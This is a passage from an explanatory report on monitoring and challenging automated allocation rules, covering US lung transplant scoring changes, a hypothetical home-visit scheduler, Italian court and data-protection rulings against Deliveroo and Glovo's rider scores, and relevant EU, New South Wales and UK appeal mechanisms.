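Overrides had also been a warning sign. Doctors can ask a national board to raise a patient's score, and Lyden and colleagues note that type O patients accounted for a disproportionate share of these exceptions, especially before the correction.

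### Patients skipped on the list

A second problem became more common after the new score was introduced: organ procurement staff skipped patients on the ranked list. When lungs become available, software ranks the compatible patients, and a procurement organization is supposed to offer the lungs in that order. Officials call it allocation out of sequence when staff skip people and place the lungs further down. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, Halpern, Singh and colleagues found 558 such cases among 7,914 lung transplants between September 2021 and June 2024. The share rose from 4% before the new score to 10% after it.

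HRSA officials suspected that compliance had fallen because of the rule rather than the people applying it. The median distance lungs travelled had risen from 193 nautical miles just before the launch to 417 by late 2023. The median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 patients on each list had also risen, from about 8 to 15, according to the lung committee's minutes for 30 October 2025 (OPTN, 2025). A representative of the procurement organizations explained that hospitals get an hour to answer the first offer and half an hour for each one after that, so reaching the twentieth patient can take more than 11 hours. At a later meeting, an HRSA representative said compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score changed allocation most, and not in the West, where it changed little.

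Other evidence fits this explanation poorly. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before staff would have had to contact many hospitals. The time between the first and last electronic notifications had shortened since the launch. Rates of skipping also ranged from zero to 30% across procurement organizations, although all of them worked under the same rule. Some of that spread reflects small numbers and different donors, but it also suggests that local habits matter.

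Then the skipping declined while the rule stayed the same. In August 2025 the US health department launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocations, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Lung cases were falling by September. By November they were back to the level before the new score, according to ISHLT (2026). Staff could hardly have stopped so quickly if they had no practical alternative, so this is the best evidence that much of the problem was staff not following the rule. The rule itself may still have contributed, because people are more likely to skip steps in a cumbersome procedure when nobody is checking.

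A fall in overrides isn't always good, either. Some committee members believed that skipping patients sometimes saves lungs that would otherwise go unused, for example when a hospital turns down a lung at the last minute. Halpern and colleagues found that the lungs placed out of order came from more medically complex donors and went to less acutely ill patients. Their data cover only transplanted lungs, so they can't show how many would otherwise have gone unused. Monitors should therefore track unused lungs alongside skipped patients. If both fall, the skipping was probably unnecessary.

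Even the number of overrides depends on how they are defined. *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025), by the head of HRSA's transplant branch, lists choices that OPTN had left to its programmers, such as which list to count when the same organ appears on several. Halpern and colleagues identified cases from four codes that staff enter when they bypass a patient. The examples in OPTN's *Staying Compliant* include two codes that Halpern and colleagues didn't use. HRSA put the share of lungs allocated out of sequence in 2024 at about 15%, while Halpern and colleagues found 10% for a period ending that June. An organization that wants overrides to trigger a review has to define them first.

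Whoever monitors the allocator also has to use the results. OPTN's reviewers used to check allocations case by case every month and ask the procurement organizations for explanations. According to OPTN's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*, HRSA found that this led to no meaningful action on non-compliance. OPTN now relies on the dashboard and on compliance reports for each organization.

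### The emergency change of November 2025

On 16 October 2025, OPTN's Board asked the lung committee for changes to the score that would reduce skipping. Two weeks later, the committee said it would oppose any change expected to increase deaths on the waiting list. It preferred to speed up efficiency measures the Board had already approved and to deal with the organizations that skipped patients most often.

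The Board still wanted a proposal by 20 November. At the 13 November meeting (OPTN, 2025), a committee member asked whether anyone could model how a new score would affect compliance, and was told that human behaviour is too unpredictable to do so. The simulations could therefore estimate how a change would affect distances and deaths, but not whether it would achieve its purpose. The member suggested enforcing the existing rule instead. An HRSA representative replied that compliance had dropped after the current score was introduced, and that this called for a policy people would find easier to follow.

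Four days later, the committee compared three new distance scales. The minutes from OPTN (2025) record that 12 members recommended no change while they monitored the trend, and do not record anyone choosing a new scale. The vice chair then asked which scale they would pick if they had to. Nine chose one that would raise the efficiency weight to 15%, and three abstained. In simulations, this option shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and cut the number of programmes among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14. It slightly increased deaths on the list, though by less than the simulation's margin of error, and slightly lowered transplant rates for children and for the shortest patients.

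The Board adopted the fallback on 20 November as an emergency action. HRSA representatives had argued that skipping patients exposed OPTN to lawsuits, that the score was designed for quick adjustment, and that two months of data would show whether the change worked. These are reasons to act, but they don't explain why the Board chose this change over the committee's advice. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organization, later used a public comment to ask the Board to explain that choice.

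### What the new weight does to distance

The published change raises placement efficiency from 10% to 15% of the score and scales everything else down in proportion. A type O patient, for example, now gets 4.72 points for blood type instead of 5. In the 2021 simulations, a 15% weight produced only nine more deaths in two years than a 10% weight, but those simulations used the old distance scales, which the Board also replaced.

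OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) prints both sets of formulas, so anyone can recalculate the effect. The old score added two scales worth up to 5 points each. For a hospital more than 90 nautical miles from the donor, the travel scale took off about 0.0009 points for every further mile. The proximity scale gave

5 × 0.875 ÷ (1 + e^(0.0025 × (miles − 1,500))).

Between 400 and 1,000 miles, a patient lost 0.54 points on the travel scale and 0.71 on the proximity scale, or 1.25 altogether. The new score uses one scale, and between those distances it gives

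15 × (0.85 − 0.6 × (miles − 400) ÷ 600).

This equals 12.75 points at 400 miles and 3.75 at 1,000, a loss of 9. The same calculation for other distances gives:

| Move away from the donor, in nautical miles | Points lost before | Points lost now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 100 to 400 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 400 to 1,000 | 1.25 | 9.00 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.33 | 0.90 |

The weight rose by half, but the number of points lost in going from 400 to 1,000 miles rose sevenfold. If the Board had changed only the weight, the loss would have been 1.88 points. The new scale accounts for over nine tenths of the increase. The Board's formal resolution includes the percentages but not the scale, which appears in the policy text that follows it.

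Nine points is nearly twice what a type O patient gets for blood type. To see what it means in medical terms, we can compare it with the points for urgency, which under the new weights are

23.61 × (25^(1 − d ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24,

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Suppose one patient is 400 miles from the donor and can expect to live the whole year, while another is 1,000 miles away and otherwise the same except for being sicker. Under the old score, the distant patient came first if they could expect to live fewer than about 275 days. Now they come first only if they can expect fewer than about 102. An auditor could put the change to the Board like this:

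> If a patient 400 miles from the donor could expect to live all year, we used to send the lung to a similar patient 1,000 miles away who could expect to live nine months. Now we send it to the distant patient only if they can expect to live less than three and a half months.

Members might well have approved this, since long journeys cost money and can delay an operation. But the range "10% to 15%" didn't show them that this was the choice.

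### Comments, expiry and results so far

The emergency change took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote. The type O correction had gone through a short comment period and still reached patients within about three months of the error's discovery. The Board could probably have consulted people before this change too.

Instead, the resolution required public comment within six months of the effective date. The change expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it following that comment. If the twelve months began on 7 May 2026, the deadline is in May 2027. This is a good safeguard because it puts the burden on supporters to justify keeping the change, rather than on opponents to get it repealed. It offers less protection to patients who lose a place on the list in the meantime.

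Comments closed on 3 July 2026. OPTN's consultation page, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, acknowledges that the change "will not completely alleviate" the skipping. ISHLT strongly opposed the change, arguing that the problem had essentially disappeared before the vote and that the modelling requested by the lung committee was unfinished. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, said shortly before the deadline that nearly 350 people had sent objections through its website. Many of these used the same template, so they show how many people objected but add few separate arguments. One separate point came from the director of a tissue-matching laboratory, who had seen no modelling for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors.

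A later study by the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University filled some of the gaps. According to RT, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, the researchers recalculated rankings for 3,917 adult candidates at 61 hospitals. Of the patients ranked in the top ten under the previous score, 23.9% fell out of it under the new one. Type O patients lost the most priority. Hospitals in the West already had about 30% fewer effectively available donors than those in the Midwest, and the new score widened such differences. These rankings are modelled, and a patient who drops to eleventh place may still get a lung, but the results suggest that the change partly undoes the 2023 correction.

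OPTN's monitoring plan should show whether that happens in practice. The lung committee is to receive selected figures every month and a detailed report every three months. These cover deaths, transplants, unused lungs and skipped patients, and most are broken down by blood type, height, antibodies, region and other characteristics. But the plan doesn't set a level at which any of these figures would trigger a review.

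Deaths will be slow to show whether a change has done harm. In the months after the type O correction, about 29 adults died or became too ill for a transplant in a typical two-month period. Chance alone could easily move that number between 19 and 40, so data from the two months that HRSA suggested couldn't reliably show even a rise of a third. Transplant rates by group should give an earlier warning, because there are many more transplants than deaths. A registry representative also told the committee that patients with less access may survive to transplant but arrive in much worse condition, which a count of deaths would miss.

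The plan handles the skipping itself better. It treats 5 August 2025 to 6 May 2026 as a separate period of "increased AOOS awareness" (AOOS stands for allocation out of sequence). Without that division, a comparison of the years before and after May 2026 would attribute to the new score a decline that began months earlier. The Board can instead compare skipping under the new score with skipping in the months when officials were watching closely and the old score still applied. If skipping was just as rare then, the new distance scale has achieved little that enforcement hadn't, and the Board would need another reason to keep it beyond May 2027.

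## Challenging an allocation or the rule behind it

Monitoring can show the people who run an optimizer that something has gone wrong, but the people who keep losing out under it may notice first. A patient in Valley, for example, can complain that the home-visit service misapplied its rule to their case, or that the rule itself is wrong. An appeals desk set up for the first complaint does not address the second.

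### Two kinds of challenge

Suppose the service had opened an appeals desk under its original settings (30 Town and 5 Valley visits a day). If every Valley patient who waited had appealed, the desk would have checked the addresses, requests and tie-breaking, found that the software had followed its rule, and rejected every appeal. Even if it had found a mistake, it could only have given one Valley patient another's place, and five people there would still have waited on an ordinary day.

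A challenge to the rule needs more information, a different right to complain and a different remedy:

| | "You handled my case wrongly" | "Your rule is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person's own data and how the rule applied to them that day | The weights and limits, the late rates for each group, and the options the owner refused |
| Standing (the right to bring the challenge) | The person who waited | Any affected group, or an organization acting for it |
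| Remedy | A corrected record and a new decision | A new rule, or a written defence of the old one |

Rules on standing, meaning who may bring a challenge, are easy to get wrong. The even-handed plan of 24 Town and 8 Valley visits would have given three of the five waiting patients a visit, but none of the five could prove they would have been one of the three. A procedure open only to people who can prove a personal loss would therefore exclude all five.

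### Explaining one late visit

Suppose the service now follows the rule the director approved, with its ten-point limit on the gap between late rates and its tie-break in favour of whoever has waited most often that month. Every working day, the same ten people in Valley ask for a visit and two of them wait. After 14 working days, eight of them have waited three times, and Rosa and one neighbour have waited twice, so Rosa and that neighbour wait on the fifteenth.

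A useful explanation tells Rosa what the nearest alternatives were, who would have lost by them and which setting ruled them out.

| Alternative | Who would have lost | What ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Visit Rosa instead of a neighbour | Someone who had already waited three times | The tie-breaking rule |
| Make a ninth Valley visit | Two people in Town | It would leave nine people waiting instead of eight, with late rates 17 points apart |
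| Pay for two more crew-hours | Nobody, but it would cost $120 | The budget. Even with the money, the software would have visited two more people in Town |

The service could put this in a short letter:

> We couldn't visit you today. Eight of your neighbours had each waited three times this month and you had waited twice, so they came first. To make one more visit in Valley, we would have had to cancel two in Town, and our rule doesn't allow such a large gap between the two places. If you have waited more than twice this month, you can call us and we will correct our records. If you think the rule is unfair, you can write to the director, who must review the rule by 30 June 2027.

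The letter doesn't identify the neighbours, and it tells Rosa where to take each kind of complaint.

Naming a single weight would have misled Rosa, because Valley gets a ninth visit only if the director both raises Valley's weight to 3 and relaxes the ten-point limit to 17 points. If the director only raised the weight, the plan would stay the same, because the limit would still forbid a ninth Valley visit. If the director only relaxed the limit, the software would switch to 26 Town and 7 Valley visits, and three people in Valley would wait instead of two.

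Researchers can produce parts of such explanations automatically. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (2021), Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck look for the smallest change in a person's figures that would have changed the decision about them. For objectives that add up weighted yes-or-no choices, they show how to find that change by solving a slightly modified version of the original problem.

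The service can use the same idea by forcing the software to include Rosa and running the day again. The new plan also has eight late visits, so only the tie-breaking rule kept her out. If the service instead forces the software to make nine Valley visits, no plan satisfies the rule. The first run shows why Rosa had to wait and her neighbour didn't, and the second shows why two people in Valley had to wait at all.

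*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that lets a user propose a change to a schedule and explains in ordinary language why the result would be infeasible or less efficient. Its efficiency checks consider moving one job or swapping two. In Valley, such a check would find the swap between Rosa and a neighbour but miss the exchange that matters for the rule, one Valley visit for two in Town. A user can therefore be given a true explanation without revealing the policy choice to them.

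### Deliveroo's booking system

Italian unions have challenged the rules that food-delivery companies use to share out work. In the first major case, decided on 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna ruled on the system that Deliveroo's riders used to book shifts. Every Monday, the 15% of riders with the best scores could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and only one or two in the third.

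One part of the score fell when a rider booked a shift and didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start, and the other part rose when a rider worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. A rider who missed a booked shift because of a strike or an illness therefore lost points, just as one who didn't feel like working did. The judge held that this was indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

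Deliveroo argued that the system did not consider anyone's reasons. But its own witness testified that staff restored riders' scores after certain accidents or a platform crash. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could consider reasons and had chosen not to in other cases. An auditor can use the same argument, because an organization's existing exceptions show what its software can do.

The unions didn't have to name a rider who had lost work, because Italian discrimination law lets them sue when a practice harms a group whose members they can't directly identify. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, sees discrimination law as a way around the long dispute over whether riders are employees. In February 2021, for example, a Florence court refused to hear a suit that unions had brought against Deliveroo under a different law, because that law protected only employees.

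The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling and pay the unions €50,000, but awarded nothing to individual riders. It couldn't order Deliveroo to stop using the score, because the company had dropped it on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling. A Deliveroo spokesperson said the ruling concerned a "historic optional booking model", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but Deliveroo never admitted that the system was discriminatory.

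### Glovo's excellence score

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, had a similar system. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, gives the weights for Florence: 45% for deliveries in the last 28 days of use, 33% for customer ratings, 17% for working at weekend dinner times and 5% for turning up to booked shifts. The software rescaled each part of the score against the city's other riders. If scores on one part ranged from 4 to 5 across a city, a rider with a 4 got zero for that part. Riders with higher scores could book shifts first, and in Rome and Milan some shifts filled up every day.

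Three unions challenged this score in Palermo, again without naming a victim. Foodinho objected that the discrimination was hypothetical, but the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled that a real potential for harm was enough and held three of the four criteria discriminatory. Rewarding frequent deliveries and work during weekend dinner hours put older riders, disabled riders and those with family duties at a disadvantage. The weekend criterion also disadvantaged Jews who keep the Sabbath, and the penalty for missed shifts disadvantaged strikers.

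Despite the ruling, a company can still reward weekend work if it shows that the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Foodinho didn't offer a specific business reason, and argued instead that the score protected riders. It also pointed out that few shifts filled up, but the judge answered that a disadvantage counts even if it is infrequent.

This time the court could examine the rule itself. It ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination, draw up a plan to remove its effects after consulting the unions, and pay them €40,000. But it refused to order an impact assessment because it found no legal basis for one. It also refused to impose a penalty of €500 for each day of delay, because the company would have to reorganize its work substantially and nobody could immediately tell whether it had complied.

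The data protection authority had already tried to change the system through the rights of individuals. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. It ordered the company to let riders contest automated decisions before a human and to check regularly that the algorithms' results were fair and accurate. The authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and ordered similar checks, according to JD Supra.

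Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery and the company sent an automatic message to his account saying it had been deactivated. In its 2024 decision, the authority found that Foodinho had made no significant change since the first order. Riders could contest only customer ratings, which made up a third of the score in Florence, and couldn't see which customer or order a rating came from. A report commissioned by Foodinho counted 198 manual changes across Italy in a week, which the authority considered far too few to show that people were making the decisions for thousands of riders.

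The second fine was €5 million. The authority again ordered human review and checks of the results. It also enforced an Italian law that forbids platforms from reducing riders' work because they turn down jobs, and found that all four parts of the score tended to have this effect. That finding concerns the allocation rule itself, although the authority left Foodinho to decide what to replace it with.

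Foodinho later abolished the incentive system. Four riders sued the company for employment rights and back pay. At a hearing in Milan in January 2026, its general manager said that it had been deleting old shift data since 19 May 2025 on its privacy officer's instructions, according to LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026). The judge therefore couldn't get the records of shifts and incentives. Privacy law requires companies to delete data they no longer need, but they need the data for as long as someone can still challenge the decisions. The home-visit service should keep its records until that period ends, and restrict access to them in the meantime.

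The most direct intervention in an objective came from a criminal investigation. Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026) reports that Foodinho came under judicial supervision on 10 February 2026 over alleged labour exploitation, after investigators found that riders earned an average of €2.50 per delivery. A Milan judge confirmed the measure and required an algorithm that could guarantee riders a constitutionally adequate income, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo*. This requirement works like a minimum number of Valley visits, because the judge specified a result and left the company to find the settings.

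Glovo then proposed to base pay on actual delivery time, including the wait at the restaurant. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Labour exploitation* puts the gain at about €200 a month for the same work. By August, the dispute had moved well beyond the booking score. That month, prosecutors opposed lifting the supervision, according to *Rider* (2026), a statement from USB, a union that wants riders to become employees.

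### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. A company may still let software decide alone in some cases, such as when a contract requires it. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

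Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In C-634/21 (December 2023), the court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. That makes it harder for an organization to call a score mere advice when its staff nearly always follow it. In C-203/22 (February 2025), the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough.

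Both rulings help individuals such as Rosa more than they help Valley. If the service were in the EU, she might get a letter like the one above, provided the missed visit affected her significantly and dispatchers did little more than approve the software's plan. But a human reviewer who applied the rule correctly would still tell her to wait.

The Platform Work Directive goes further, but it protects only people who work through digital platforms. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions and the relative importance of each. Workers can get an explanation of a decision and request a review, and the platform must answer the request within two weeks. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of these decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must act,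 which may mean changing the system or stopping its use.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so what a worker can demand depends partly on what their country has enacted. For example, part of Italy's decree-law on platform work has no counterpart in the directive, according to a memorandum to the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of the Italian parliament.

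The EU's AI Act treats some systems that allocate work or decide who gets essential public services as high-risk. Developers must document what they designed these systems to optimize for, but the documentation is for regulators, and the duties for these uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. A conventional optimizer with hand-set weights may also be exempt, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude some established optimization methods from the definition of AI.

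The New South Wales law on digital work systems avoids that difficulty by covering algorithms and automation as well as AI. It requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that software which allocates work doesn't endanger workers' health and safety. They must consider whether it creates unreasonable workloads or performance targets, excessive surveillance, or discrimination. Union officials with a safety permit can inspect a system when they suspect a breach. A nurse could therefore challenge an objective that keeps adding visits to her shift without first finding a mistake in her own schedule.

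| Law | Effect on an individual decision | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation, human review and a right to contest | Indirect: an authority can order checks of the results |
| Discrimination law, as in Bologna and Palermo | Possible compensation | Direct, if a criterion harms a protected group without justification |
| Platform Work Directive | Explanation and review for platform workers | Partial: disclosure, evaluation and, in some cases, changes to the system |
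| AI Act, from December 2027 | Explanation of the system's role in some decisions | Partial: developers document the objective for regulators |
| New South Wales law | Protection if the work allocated is unsafe | Direct, but only for risks to workers' health and safety |

These laws would give a patient in Valley little help in changing the rule. The directive and the New South Wales law protect workers, and discrimination law generally doesn't forbid treating people differently because of their address. Discrimination law might help if, for example, people in Valley were mostly from an ethnic minority. Otherwise the service itself has to give patients a right to challenge the rule. It could promise that if ten patients or a patients' organization do so, the director will publish the late rates, reconsider the refused options and answer in writing within a month.

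### The UK liver appeals panel

The UK's National Appeals Panel for liver transplants shows that a narrower procedure can work well. Since 2011 it has considered patients who don't meet the standard criteria for the waiting list but whose doctors believe they should be on it. The hospital sends the case to a chair, who screens it and passes it to the country's seven liver transplant centres. The appealing hospital can't vote, and an adult's appeal normally succeeds if four of the other centres support it.

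From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128 of them, or 86%. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. These results suggest the panel chose patients who could benefit, but patients depend on their hospital to submit an appeal, so some who deserved one may not have got it.

Approval lets a patient join the list but doesn't guarantee a liver. Of the 23 approved adults who had no transplant, ten left the list because their condition deteriorated and two died waiting. The panel can admit someone to the super-urgent list, which has priority, but it doesn't change how the ordinary list ranks patients. A young patient who objects that the liver score ignores survival beyond five years can't challenge that cut-off through the panel.

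Exceptions can still be evidence against a rule, as those for patients with blood type O were under the US lung score. The liver panel has repeatedly granted appeals for some conditions, such as acute intermittent porphyria, which raises the question of whether the standard criteria should include them. The home-visit service should therefore record the reason for every appeal, including rejected appeals. If many people appeal because the rule treats insulin injections like check-ups, the director should reconsider the rule instead of leaving the desk to grant exceptions one by one.

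### Objections to opening the rule to challenge

One objection to publishing the rule is that people will game it. Rosa's service favours whoever has waited most often in the month, so patients could request visits they don't need to collect waits. But publishing the rule would also expose a flaw, which is that someone who asked 20 times and waited four times comes before someone who asked four times and waited three. Ranking patients by the share of their requests that had to wait would rightly put the second patient first, and asking more often would no longer help.

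Secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of gaming either. Foodinho looked for riders who used bots, for example by checking whether someone had booked shifts on different days within a second of each other. The bots exploited the race to book, which would have existed whatever weights the score used. An organization can reasonably keep its fraud checks secret while publishing the rule they protect.

Vendors may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a fair reason to protect source code, but a challenger usually needs only the weights, which the customer often chose, the results for each group and a way to test alternatives. If the dispute involves a trade secret, the ruling in C-203/22 requires the company to give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

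Withholding a formula can also hurt the company. In the Bologna case, Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the scores, so the judge relied on witnesses and the company's website to find that late cancellations could lower them. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, calls the ban on discrimination a powerful way to get employers to disclose their algorithms.

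Delay is a stronger objection, because the service can't hold up the schedule for a hearing every morning. Most appeals about a single visit can only change the next day's plan. Urgent cases need a faster route, such as the liver panel's. Centres have 12 hours to respond to a super-urgent appeal, while ordinary decisions take up to five working days. The service can keep using a rule while the director considers a challenge to it, as long as there is a deadline. Without one, the organization benefits from delay. The Bologna case took just over a year, and more than three years passed between the authority's two orders against Foodinho.

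Appeals favour people who are articulate, persistent or well connected. This matters more in scheduling than in many other settings, because a visit won on appeal usually comes from someone else. If the desk gives Rosa a quieter neighbour's place because she argued well, the neighbour has to wait. The desk should decide appeals by the published rule, and when it finds an error, it should correct the records of everyone affected, including people who never complained.

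Letting organizations challenge the rule reduces this problem, because one complaint can then cover everybody in the same position. But an organization may speak mainly for its most active members, who may be as untypical as the parents who protested in Boston. The director should therefore compare who has complained with who has waited, and ask the patients who have waited longest what they think before answering the complaints.
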